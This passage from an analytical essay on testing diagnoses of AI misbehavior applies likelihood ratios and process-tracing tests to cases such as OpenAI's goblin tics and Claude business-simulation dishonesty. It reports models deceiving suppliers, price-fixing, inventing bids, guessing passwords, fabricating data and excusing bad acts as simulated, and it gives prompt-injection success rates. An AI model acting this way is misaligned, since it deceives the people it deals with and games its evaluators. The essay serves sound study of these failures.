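| Straw in the wind | The model opens fewer practical answers with a compliment | 60% | 45% | 1.3 to 1 for A | 1.4 to 1 against A |
| Hoop | Flattery also falls for users' photographs, which the training never covered | 95% | 50% | 1.9 to 1 for A | 10 to 1 against A |
| Smoking gun | The model starts telling users, unprompted, about shortcuts it took in earlier tasks | 20% | 1% | 20 to 1 for A | 1.2 to 1 against A |
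| Doubly decisive | After six new fixes, each very different from the appraisals, flattery falls in at least three cases | 88% | 5% | 18 to 1 for A | 8 to 1 against A |

A straw-in-the-wind test gives weak evidence whether the diagnosis passes or fails, though several independent ones that agree can add up to a strong case. A diagnosis must pass a hoop test to remain plausible. For example, a general trait should certainly affect the model's response to photographs, but a lesson about praising whatever users show might too, so passing gives the general-trait diagnosis a little support.

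Finding a smoking gun strongly supports an explanation, but failing to find one weakens it only slightly. If the model volunteered its old shortcuts, that would support the general trait, because the change would be hard to explain if the lesson were confined to praising users' work. Its failure to volunteer them would not be enough to reject the trait. Bennett gives a milder example, in which the evidence has a 20% chance of appearing if an explanation is true and a 5% chance if it is false. Finding the evidence raises confidence in the explanation from 40% to 73%, while failing to find it lowers confidence only to 36%. Fairfield and Charman object that a ratio of 4 between the two chances is too weak to count as a smoking gun.

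Doubly decisive tests are rare, but Collier notes that investigators can get the same effect by combining weaker tests. The example in the table assumes that each new fix reduces flattery 65% of the time under A and 15% under B, as with the training on honesty between friends. It also assumes that the six outcomes are independent, which would be hard to arrange and to test.

The same evidence can belong to different categories depending on how unusual it is. Collier illustrates this with a Sherlock Holmes story in which a dead horse trainer has a surgical knife. If trainers almost never carry such knives, it is a smoking gun for a plan to harm the horse. If carrying one is merely odd, it is a straw in the wind. Investigators can measure how unusual a model's side effect is by comparing it with the control arm. If the model in the control arm also starts confessing its shortcuts, the confessions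 don't count as a smoking gun.

Fairfield and Charman consider the four categories unnecessary, because evidence differs by degree and Bayes' rule treats it all alike. Collier also calls the categories a heuristic and warns against applying them rigidly. Likelihood ratios are better for scoring results, since they distinguish a 4-to-1 result from a 40-to-1 result that might fall in the same category. The categories are more useful for choosing tests. For example, if every row of a prediction table is a hoop test for the favored diagnosis, even a perfect result will not confirm it.

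### Whether a failed prediction refutes the diagnosis

Diagnosis A predicted that false reports would fall, and they didn't. Its supporters might reply that the model does have a general trait, but that training on 2,000 appraisals of users' work was too narrow to change it. The failed prediction would then count against an assumption about how the effects of training spread, not against the diagnosis.

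The physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine made a general version of this objection. A hypothesis predicts nothing without auxiliary assumptions, so a failed prediction shows only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong. Bennett applies the point to process tracing, where a test may fail because of a mistaken assumption about how investigators observed or measured the evidence.

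The objection is serious here because researchers still disagree about how the effects of training spread. Li and colleagues doubt that existing explanations of emergent misalignment generalize, partly because those explanations depend heavily on particular training datasets. An investigator who uses one of them to predict side effects could make wrong predictions even with the right diagnosis.

However, blaming an assumption has consequences, and investigators can calculate them. Suppose they assume that training on frank appraisals would affect a general trait, if the model has one, and think this assumption is two-thirds likely to be true. If it is true, then under A, flattery elsewhere has a 90% chance of falling and false reports have an 80% chance. If it is false, the chances are 30% and 20%. Weighting these chances by how likely the assumption is to be true or false gives the 0.7 and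 0.6 in the first table.

The observed pattern was that flattery fell elsewhere and false reports did not. Its probability under A is

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times0.9\times0.2+\tfrac{1}{3}\times0.3\times0.8=0.12+0.08=0.20$$

The probability of getting both results is 0.20 under A and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 under B, so the likelihood ratio is 1.25, lower than the 1.75 from treating the two results as independent. Starting from even odds, the probability of A is 56%, not 64%. Supporters of A might explain their failed prediction by saying that the training didn't reach the trait, but in that case their successful prediction, that flattery would fall in other settings, would probably have failed too. If A is true, the two results lower the chance that the training reached the trait only from 67% to 60%.

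Investigators could also test the assumption separately by training a general eagerness to please into one copy of an unaffected model and a habit of praising users' work into another, then applying the same fix to both. If the first copy then makes fewer false reports, the fix can affect a general trait. Repeating the experiment with several copies would also let investigators replace the guesses in both columns of the table with measured probabilities. However, a trait planted in a few days may be easier to remove than one that developed throughout training, or may influence different behaviors.

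### Causes nobody listed, and explanations fitted afterwards

A likelihood ratio only compares the listed diagnoses with each other, so it can't show whether any of them is true. Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, illustrates this with swans. Seeing one white swan makes "90% of swans are white" infinitely better supported than "all swans are black," since the second allows no white swans. But one white swan is almost no evidence that the figure is 90% rather than 30%.

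The same problem affects the first table. Assuming independence, the two informative results had a combined probability of 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 under A and 0.16 under B. Under an added "none of these" column that gives each result a 50% chance, the combined probability is 0.25, only slightly below A's. With starting probabilities of 40% for A, 40% for B and 20% for "none of these," A ends at 50%, B at 28% and "none of these" at 22%.

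Fairfield and Charman would object to the "none of these" column. They argue that the probability of evidence "if the hypothesis is false" is meaningless until somebody specifies the alternatives. In their example, detectives find a suspect's glove at a murder scene. An innocent suspect's glove could easily be there if the only other suspect is a bitter former spouse with access to the suspect's belongings, but probably not if the only other suspect is a stranger. This is a good reason to compare A with each named rival and never with "not A." The "none of these" column is only a minimum standard. A diagnosis that can't beat it has not explained the results, even if it is far ahead of its rivals.

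Once the results are in, someone can always propose a diagnosis that fits them better. Suppose an investigator suggests diagnosis C, that the model's flattery comes from a general trait but its false reports come from a separate habit. C gives each of the two informative results a 95% chance, or about 90% for both, so the results are more than 3 times as likely under C as under A and more than 5 times as likely as under B. Mayo quotes the statistician George Barnard on the extreme case, the hypothesis that "things just had to turn out the way they actually did," which makes any set of results certain.

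Mayo's severity requirement rules out this kind of support. Results count as evidence for a hypothesis only to the extent that the hypothesis passed a test that would probably have exposed it if it were false. Diagnosis C passed no such test. If false reports had fallen, the investigator would have proposed a different diagnosis to fit, so the chance of finding one that fit was close to 100% whether or not it was true. A likelihood ratio can't reflect this, because it depends only on the results that occurred, not on what the investigator would have done if the results had been different.

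Defenders of likelihood ratios reply that timing, if it matters at all, should affect how plausible a hypothesis was to begin with, since the results are equally probable under C whenever somebody thinks of it. Two informative results could have come out in four ways, and somebody could have written a diagnosis to fit each. If investigators reserve 20% of their starting probability for such tailor-made diagnoses and divide it equally, C gets 5%. Diagnosis A, which started at 40%, then stays well ahead (0.40 × 0.28 = 0.11, against 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045). Mayo answers that a low starting probability doesn't address the problem, which is the test's inability to find errors, however believable the hypothesis is.

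The dispute makes little difference in practice. The 0.045 is close to the 0.05 that the same arithmetic gives the "none of these" column (0.20 × 0.25), because that column in effect stands for all the explanations nobody has written yet. Both sides can agree that C needs a new test. Mayo's account is clearer about how to test it, by choosing a fix whose side effects would probably contradict C if C were wrong.

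An explanation drawn from the results can be credible if the method that produced it is rarely wrong. Mayo (2008) gives the example of measuring a desk and concluding that it has the measured length. The hypothesis comes straight from the data, but a good ruler would rarely give that reading for a desk of a different length. Similarly, if a tool that traces behaviors to training data had found the right cause in, say, 45 of 50 models with planted causes, its diagnosis of a new model would deserve some credit even before a further experiment. An investigator's intuition about a surprising table deserves less credit because it has no such record.

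If investigators fill in the table of probabilities before seeing the results, and one of the diagnoses is true, the chance that the results will favor a particular false diagnosis over it by more than 20 to 1 is less than 1 in 20. This holds even if they add results one at a time and stop when the ratio looks good, as long as they never adjust the probabilities to fit. Explanations written after the results don't have this guarantee. With five diagnoses, four of them false, the chance that at least one false diagnosis beats the true one by that much could be as high as 20%, and keeping it below 5% would require a ratio of 80 to 1. The guarantee also assumes that the probabilities are accurate, so overconfident tables will mislead more often.

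### Criteria for a confirmed signature

Nobody has set a standard for when a pattern of side effects confirms a diagnosis. The following proposal combines the requirements above with those for measurement. The last two criteria concern the cause itself, and meeting either one would be enough.

| Criterion | Essential? | The error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| The investigators stated the pattern before the fix | Yes | Fitting an explanation to the results |
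| The pattern was unlikely under every listed rival | Yes | Taking credit for common side effects |
| The changes had the predicted direction and size | Direction always, size only where rivals agree on direction | Counting any change as a success |
| The no-change predictions held | Yes | Mistaking a general disturbance for a specific effect |
| The pattern appeared again in new training runs | Yes, if the fix involves training | Mistaking an accident of one run for an effect of the fix |
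| A second fix, derived from the same diagnosis, reproduced the pattern | One of these two | Mistaking a property of the fix for evidence about the cause |
| The changes reversed when the investigators restored the cause | One of these two | Mistaking something that accompanies the cause for the cause |

A diagnosis counts as confirmed only if every rival makes the observed pattern unlikely, so the score should be its ratio over the closest rival. A ratio of 50 to 1 over the reward diagnosis does not confirm a diagnosis if the cue diagnosis predicts the same pattern. A reasonable threshold is 20 to 1, or higher if the list of rivals is long. The "none of these" column should be among the rivals, though a diagnosis needs several fairly specific predictions to beat it by 20 to 1.

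The size of a predicted change matters less than its direction, because investigators forecast size badly. But when several diagnoses predict that the model will agree less with mistaken opinions, only the size of the drop can distinguish them. In such cases, a drop of 3 points should count as a failure for a diagnosis that predicted 20.

The investigators should use equivalence tests to check predictions that a behavior will not change. These predictions are essential because a diagnosis of "something general" will correctly predict many changes if the fix disturbs the whole model. With many no-change predictions, one could fail by chance, so the investigators should decide beforehand how many must hold.

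Repeating the training also has a precedent. In their study of human forecasters, Ye and colleagues credited a dataset with causing a behavior only if two copies, trained with different random seeds, both showed it. Li and colleagues' experiments on judging strings of parentheses give a stronger reason to repeat it, because the rule a model learned depended partly on the random seed. If a developer retrains a chatbot from an early stage, the new copy may flatter for a different reason from the original. A side effect that appears in half the copies might then mean that the diagnosis is true of half of them.

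The second fix is the best protection against a wrong assumption about how training spreads. Frank appraisals and conversations about honesty with friends could both reduce flattery through a general trait, but they contain different examples and would probably fail in different ways. In the earlier tables, a rise in admitted errors after the appraisals favored the agreeable-character diagnosis over the reward diagnosis by 7 to 1, and a fall in flattery after the conversations favored it by 4.3 to 1. If the two results are independent, the combined ratio is 30 to 1. If frankness and admitting errors were already linked in the model, the first ratio is only 2.8 to 1 and the combined ratio is 12 to 1, which falls short of confirmation.

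The most direct check is to restore the cause. If developers suspect the tutoring dataset, they can retrain without it, record the side effects, and then add it back. If flattery returns, that alone is weak evidence, because training on tutors who praise beginners might cause flattery in almost any model. The evidence is stronger if the other rows of the table also return to their old values, and the rows that should be unconnected under the diagnosis don't change.

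The same parentheses experiments show why such a check is needed. Li and colleagues studied attention heads, the parts of a model that determine which earlier symbols it uses at each step. Some heads tracked whether a closing parenthesis had come too early, and models with such heads usually applied the stricter nesting rule to unfamiliar strings. But when the researchers disabled these heads, they found that some had been suppressing the nesting rule. Similarly, a diagnosis could predict every side effect correctly and still name something that only accompanies the cause.

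Restoring the cause can't be required in every case, because some causes are too expensive or impossible to restore. If the model flatters because of something in its pretraining, for example, few developers could afford to repeat pretraining twice. They can still run a second fix, and should before treating the diagnosis as established. If they do neither check, meeting the first five criteria justifies saying that the predicted signature appeared after this fix and that the diagnosis is ahead of its listed rivals.

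The example at the start of this section fails the second criterion, with a ratio of 1.25 or 1.75, and A's prediction about false reports was also wrong in direction. The most useful next experiment would probably be to plant a general trait in a copy of the model and test whether the fix could have changed false reports at all.

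## Three published investigations checked against the method

Developers investigate misbehavior mainly to get rid of it, so a published case is unlikely to meet all the criteria for a confirmed signature. Three investigations from 2026 still gathered enough evidence to be worth checking against those criteria. None of the developers published a prediction table, so the predictions below were reconstructed after the results were known, which makes them easier to get right.

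### OpenAI's goblins

From GPT-5.1 onward, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors. The company first measured this in November 2025, after users complained that the model was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in a check of verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. When GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase, OpenAI looked for the cause.

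The model might have picked up a fashion from the internet. The system prompt for "Nerdy", a personality that users could select, might also have caused the habit without any influence from a reward, because the prompt told the model to be playful and to enjoy the world's strangeness. Or the reward used to train the personality might have favored creature words, in which case the habit could have stayed tied to the Nerdy prompt or spread beyond it.

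| Observation | Internet fashion | Nerdy prompt alone | Reward, habit tied to the prompt | Reward, habit spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nerdy produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of "goblin" mentions | Unlikely | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| During training, mentions also rose without the Nerdy prompt | Possible | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely |
| Mentions fell after OpenAI retired Nerdy | Unlikely | Likely | Likely | Likely |
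| Mentions rose again in GPT-5.5, which never had Nerdy | Possible | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely |

The concentration of mentions in one personality is strong evidence against an internet fashion as the cause, since a fashion should have affected all of ChatGPT more evenly. The two percentages imply that Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. But the prompt alone could have caused this, and so could users who choose a nerdy assistant and talk to it about fantasy games.

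OpenAI then compared outputs from RL that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The Nerdy reward tended to score the creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the datasets, whereas a reward with no preference would favor them in about half. Even with only 21 datasets, the smallest number that could give 76.2%, a share this high would occur by chance about once in 75 tries. That calculation overstates the evidence somewhat, because OpenAI singled out this reward after seeing that it stood out. The comparison also shows only that the reward favored such outputs. In an earlier example, models failed to exploit some of their graders' biases, so more evidence is needed to show that this reward made the model use these words more often.

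OpenAI next tracked mentions of creatures during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. If the rate with the prompt had gone from 1% to 4%, for example, the rate without it might have gone from 0.02% to 0.08%. This is evidence against the prompt alone being the cause, since the prompt did not change during training, and against a habit tied to the prompt. It does not rule out some other part of training that favored creatures everywhere, which would also raise both rates in proportion. OpenAI could have tested that by repeating the training from the same starting point without the Nerdy reward, but it does not report such a run.

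The fall in goblin mentions after Nerdy's retirement in mid-March is weak evidence about what training had done to the model's parameters, because mentions could fall without the parameters changing. Nerdy accounted for two thirds of the mentions, so removing it should reduce them by about two thirds whether the prompt or the reward caused the habit, provided its former users then see goblins at the ordinary rate. A much smaller fall would have suggested that the users themselves were prompting the goblins.

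GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with Nerdy. This is the missing evidence that the habit did not need the prompt. GPT-5.5's training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI also found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in its fine-tuning data, which suggests a feedback loop. In such a loop, a reward favors playful outputs, some of which mention goblins. Developers then reuse those outputs as fine-tuning data, and the next model mentions goblins more readily.

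However, GPT-5.5 differs from GPT-5.4 in many ways, so an internet fashion or a different reward could also explain its mentions of goblins. Even if the Nerdy reward did start the habit, the rise does not show whether the reward itself or the reused data carried it into the new model. OpenAI's later repair will not show this either, because it removed the reward and filtered the data together. Training one copy with only the reward removed and another with only the data filtered would show how much each contributed.

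The same search identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. If OpenAI had predicted before the repair that the other tic words would decline along with "goblin" but "frog" would not, the prediction of no change for "frog" would have been useful. Without that prediction, a general drift toward plainer prose could explain a decline in "goblin" just as well.

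OpenAI instructed Codex, its coding tool, not to mention goblins, and published a command that removes the instruction, so anyone can measure what the fix does. But the instruction should work under every diagnosis in the table, so seeing it work would not show which diagnosis is right.

### The business training dropped from Claude Opus 4.8

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 confirms the main facts of the second case. Opus 4.7 had been trained in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents. Anthropic found that this training had contributed to misbehavior, including dishonesty, and left it out of Opus 4.8. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation of running a vending-machine business, Opus 4.8 did not repeat Opus 4.7's misconduct, but it was less successful. Scammers fooled it more often, and it negotiated worse deals. The passage gives no figures for the dishonesty and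 does not describe the experiment that traced it to the training.

Andon Labs, which runs the simulation, reports in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". Opus 4.7 bargained suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. Of the deceptive and power-seeking behaviors seen in recent Claude models, Andon Labs found only price-fixing in Opus 4.8, and it was less frequent.

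Suppose the rival diagnoses are that business training taught Opus 4.7 to deceive, that some other part of its training did, and that the model lied because it regarded the simulation as a game. All three predict that a model without business training will be worse at business, and that a model without practice against adversaries will be easier to cheat. Lower earnings and greater gullibility therefore have a likelihood ratio near 1. They are drawbacks of the fix that developers need to know about, but they are almost no evidence about why Opus 4.7 was dishonest.

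The earnings are unreliable even as a measure of lost skill. At its "Max" reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, so it ran out of room and had to condense its memory of events more than twice as often. It did much better at the lower "High" setting, though still worse than Opus 4.7. It also underperformed on Blueprint-Bench 2, a test of spatial reasoning, and the loss of business training gives no reason to expect that.

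The fall in deception is the result that could favor the business-training diagnosis, but Opus 4.8 was a new model with many other changes. It was also more honest in settings unrelated to commerce. In its launch announcement, Anthropic reports that the model was about four times less likely than its predecessor to leave flaws in its own code unmentioned, and the system card describes a tenfold drop in overconfidence on one test. If the business training had made the model generally dishonest, removing it could explain these gains, but so could better honesty training.

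Claude Mythos Preview had deceived others in the Vending-Bench simulation, yet it scored better than Opus 4.8 on a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. It also admitted to being an AI in every test where it was instructed to play a human professional, compared with 97% for Opus 4.8. Its honesty in those tests evidently did not carry over to the simulation, which fits a cause confined to business or games better than a general trait.

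Opus 4.8's reasons for behaving well also count against the diagnosis. When it declined an unethical deal, it seemed to Andon Labs to fear consequences such as a penalty programmed into the simulation, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had often cited ethics. If the business training had overlaid a model that was honest on principle, removing it should have brought back the ethical reasoning. Anthropic also reports that Opus 4.8 speculated more about how graders would assess its work. It considers this trend concerning but found no resulting increase in bad behavior. Some of the improvement in the simulation may therefore come from the model expecting punishment.

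One proposed side effect, greater vulnerability to prompt injection, is less closely related to the simulation. In these attacks, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads during a task, such as an email. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, strongly suspects that dropping the adversarial training made the model more vulnerable to them. When the models operated a computer through its screen, with reasoning on and no added safeguards, attackers who had 200 attempts succeeded in 7 of 14 test cases against Opus 4.8 and 1 of 14 against Opus 4.7.

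In web browsing, however, attacks succeeded in 63% of scenarios against Opus 4.8 and 78% against Opus 4.7. This comparison probably understates the relative vulnerability of Opus 4.8, because professional testers had developed the attacks against Opus 4.7. Still, the conjecture predicts more vulnerability everywhere, so this exception needs an explanation. The conjecture also came after the results, so it needs a separate test.

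Later models offer a rough check on the main diagnosis:

| Model | Business performance | Deception in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | High | Yes |
| Opus 4.8 | Lower | None found, apart from some price-fixing |
| Fable 5 | Below Opus 4.7 at every reasoning setting | Yes |
| Opus 5 | Record average balance of $11,182 | Yes |

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that lied to a supplier about a cheaper rival quote. In separate business simulations, the model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 10% of the time. Deception can evidently return even when the earnings do not. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 invented supplier bids while earning its record.

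Anthropic said in May that it was working on new training to improve business skills without the misconduct. If Opus 5 received such training, the return of both earnings and deception would look like the effect of bringing business training back. Fable 5 would be harder to explain, since either it deceived without business training or it had the training and still earned little. The table isn't enough to choose between the diagnoses without knowing how each model was trained, but comparing two copies of one model that differ only in business training could be.

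### Biased reasoning in Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic's search for the source of biased reasoning in Claude Mythos 5 is the most cautious of the three. Biased reasoning here means reading evidence selectively to justify an action, for example by deciding that publishing a harmful package to a software registry "isn't really" attacking the registry. In a 2026 analysis prompted by Mythos 5's conduct in a cybersecurity test, Anthropic examined its models and training data but could not identify a single root cause.

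One possible cause of the biased reasoning was RL, because some training environments (practice tasks with a scoring rule) might have rewarded the model for arguing its way around a constraint. If so, biased reasoning should have become more common as RL went on. Anthropic used a language model to flag training episodes in which a model recognized a constraint and then reasoned its way around it. In Mythos 5, the share of flagged episodes fell from 3.4% early in RL to 2.0% late in RL. It also fell in Mythos Preview and stayed roughly flat in three other models.

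That is evidence against a reward that consistently favored the behavior. Kutasov and colleagues made a similar argument about blackmail, and the argument here has a similar weakness, because the training episodes may not have measured the behavior that mattered. The flagged cases were mild. The model reasoned in 42% of them that the tests would not check something, and it excused itself in only 0.5% on the grounds that the situation wasn't real, as it had in the cybersecurity test.

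Anthropic also built 12 simulated scenarios and ran each one five times on every model, with a grader scoring the bias from 1 (best) to 10. The training measurements did not predict those scores:

| Model | Flagged training episodes, late in RL | Bad acts excused as simulated, in certain computer and website tasks, late in RL | Average bias score in the scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 2.1% | 0.081% | 2.4 |
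| Mythos 5 | 2.0% | 0.14% | 4.1 |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% | 0.21% | 1.7 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 2.5% | 0.022% | 1.6 |

Mythos 5 had the lowest rate of flagged episodes late in RL and the worst score in the scenarios. Opus 5 excused more bad acts as simulated than Mythos 5 did late in training, yet it scored much better. A flat or falling trend in the training data is therefore weak evidence about severe bias. Anthropic built the scenarios to bring out the bias in Mythos 5 and other existing models, so the scores may also favor the newer models.

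A more specific diagnosis is that Mythos 5 had learned to assume that its surroundings were simulated. Most training environments are simulations, so the assumption was usually right. In some computer tasks, a flaw had left out the intended solution. The model guessed passwords or made up data instead, and justified this as acceptable in a mock setting. This excuse appeared in 0.65% of episodes in these families of tasks early in RL and 0.14% late in RL. Again there is no sign that the habit grew, but if the rate started high, the model could still be more inclined to make the excuse than its sibling models, even after the decline.

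In the strongest experiment, which tested a fix, Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through RL and trained a copy on more environments designed to teach appropriate boundaries. In one kind of environment, the developers make an ordinary task impossible and reward the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. The average bias score was 5.2 before the added training, 2.8 in the copy that received it, and 4.1 in the final Mythos 5, which continued training without it.

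The final Mythos 5 is the control. Ordinary training lowered its score by 1.1 points, so only the remaining 1.3 points of the copy's 2.4-point improvement can be credited to the added environments. Anthropic calls the reduction significant, but it compared only one training run of each kind. Variation between runs matters here because Anthropic had earlier dismissed a small decline in alignment between two versions of Mythos 5 as ordinary variation of this kind.

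Even a reliable reduction would not show the cause. Practice in accepting failure should make a model less inclined to rationalize, whether the habit came from a flawed reward, too little alignment training or an assumption that it was in a simulation. Anthropic accordingly treats the added training as a likely reason for its newer models' improvement and leaves the root cause open.

The choice between two versions of Mythos 5 shows how side effects can mislead developers. Version one included early alignment environments. Version two left them out, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy. Its training also penalized unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found version two more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now believes that the environments were not particularly responsible for the laziness and that leaving them out was a mistake.

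Because the two changes were made together, it is unclear which change caused which effect. The penalty on clarifying questions might have contributed to the bias, since it gives a model more incentive to resolve doubts in its own favor. Comparing four copies of the model, one with both changes, one with neither, and one with each change alone, would have separated the effects.

The kinds of excuse Anthropic recorded would make good rows for a prediction table. If Mythos 5 assumes that everything is simulated, then training on cases where apparent simulations turn out to be real should reduce the excuse "this isn't real" and leave others, such as dismissing a failed test as a fluke, about as common as before. If it tends to rationalize in general, the training should reduce both kinds of excuse.

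### How the cases fare on the criteria

| Criterion | Goblins | Business training | Biased reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern stated before the fix | None published | None published | No, Anthropic was not yet tracking the behavior closely |
| Unlikely under every listed rival | Partly, since another cause in training remains possible | No | No |
| Predicted direction and size | Direction fits, no size given | Direction fits, no size given | Direction fits, no size given |
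| No-change predictions held | None published | None published | None published |
| Same pattern in new training runs | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Second fix reproduced the pattern | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Changes reversed when the cause returned | Not shown | Unclear | Not shown |

The goblin diagnosis is nevertheless well supported by evidence from several independent sources, including two results that would have been surprising if the prompt alone were responsible. The business-training diagnosis rests mostly on Anthropic's unpublished investigation. The third case has no diagnosis to confirm, and the company was right not to present its successful fix as a diagnosis.

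The blanks in the fifth row are understandable because repeating the training of a frontier model is expensive. The blanks in the first and fourth rows are harder to excuse. Writing down a few things expected to change and a few expected to stay the same takes almost no effort, and Anthropic already runs audits that score its models on dozens of behaviors.

### How often a plausible explanation survives a test

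All three investigations relied at some point on an explanation that sounded right. *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026) provides the best available evidence on how often such explanations are correct, at least when they concern the prompt.

The CHIVE pipeline starts by sampling 30 responses to each prompt and looking for unexpected behavior that occurs in at least 30% of them. It then sets a yes-or-no question for recognizing that behavior. An AI investigator typically proposes causes and tests them with 10 to 15 edits to the prompt, drawing 30 new responses for each edit. The question stays the same throughout, so the investigator can't redefine the behavior to suit a result.

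In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misread a short program and gave the wrong range for its random numbers in 26 of 30 responses. The investigator suspected that the parameter names "max" and "min" caused the error. After the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses.

The researchers turned each investigation into up to four claims, each saying that a particular edit would change the behavior. A claim counted as true if the edit shifted the rate by 50 points or more, and as false if it shifted the rate by 15 points or less. The false claims are plausible too, because the investigator had thought them worth testing. For Gemma, 1,408 investigations gave 4,433 claims.

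These data show how well a capable judge can predict which explanations will survive. Claude Opus 4.8 read each conversation and the proposed edit without seeing the outcome. On the final 1,294 claims for Gemma, it correctly classified 73% of the true claims and 74% of the false ones. The data can't give an overall survival rate, because the researchers selected up to two true and two false claims from each investigation and later balanced the two groups.

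By those figures, about 76% of the explanations that Opus 4.8 endorsed held up in the experiment, compared with 53% of the whole set. Its endorsement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.73 / 0.26, or 2.8, which is useful but far below the 20 to 1 proposed for a confirmed signature. Even 2.8 is probably an overestimate, because the researchers had removed vague explanations and edits with middling effects. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked the claims about as well as Opus 4.8 did.

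Whether a claim survives also depends on how someone carries out the test. The researchers had another agent redo each edit from a description of its purpose, and 88% to 90% of the claims held up, depending on the model and the source of prompts. The rest may have depended on incidental wording. Investigators who find an edit that removes a behavior should try a second version of it before believing the explanation.

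The researchers gave the predictor three tools that describe a model's activations, and none improved its predictions on either of the two models they tested. One tool's descriptions made the causal relationship explicit for only 3 of 479 true claims. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier studies, where researchers planted an unusual behavior by fine-tuning and asked an investigator to find it. Success with planted causes is therefore weaker evidence than it might appear that a tool or diagnostic method will work on natural ones.

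Investigators seem more likely to think of the right diagnosis than to know which of their candidates is right. The researchers took four behaviors whose causes an earlier team had found with one of these tools, and asked two older Claude models to guess each cause from only a description of the behavior. For every behavior, the known cause was among a model's first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts.

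Asking the model to explain itself is no substitute for a test. In one experiment, a user asked whether the writer of an online post had behaved badly and added an opinion. The researchers then asked the model whether removing that opinion would change its answer. Qwen3-8B always said yes and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B always said no, whether or not the opinion had mattered. After training on other examples of its own behavior, Qwen3-8B said yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of the cases where it had not. But in a separate test, a different model trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B predicted Qwen3-8B's behavior just as well, so there was no sign that Qwen3-8B had special access to its own reasons.

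An investigation of this kind costs one or two dollars in fees for the AI investigator, far less than retraining. For the flattering model, it could show within about an hour whether removing "I've been working on this" stops the praise, and so whether to give the cue diagnosis a column. But it would miss a habit too rare to reach the 30% threshold, as mentions of goblins probably were in most conversations.
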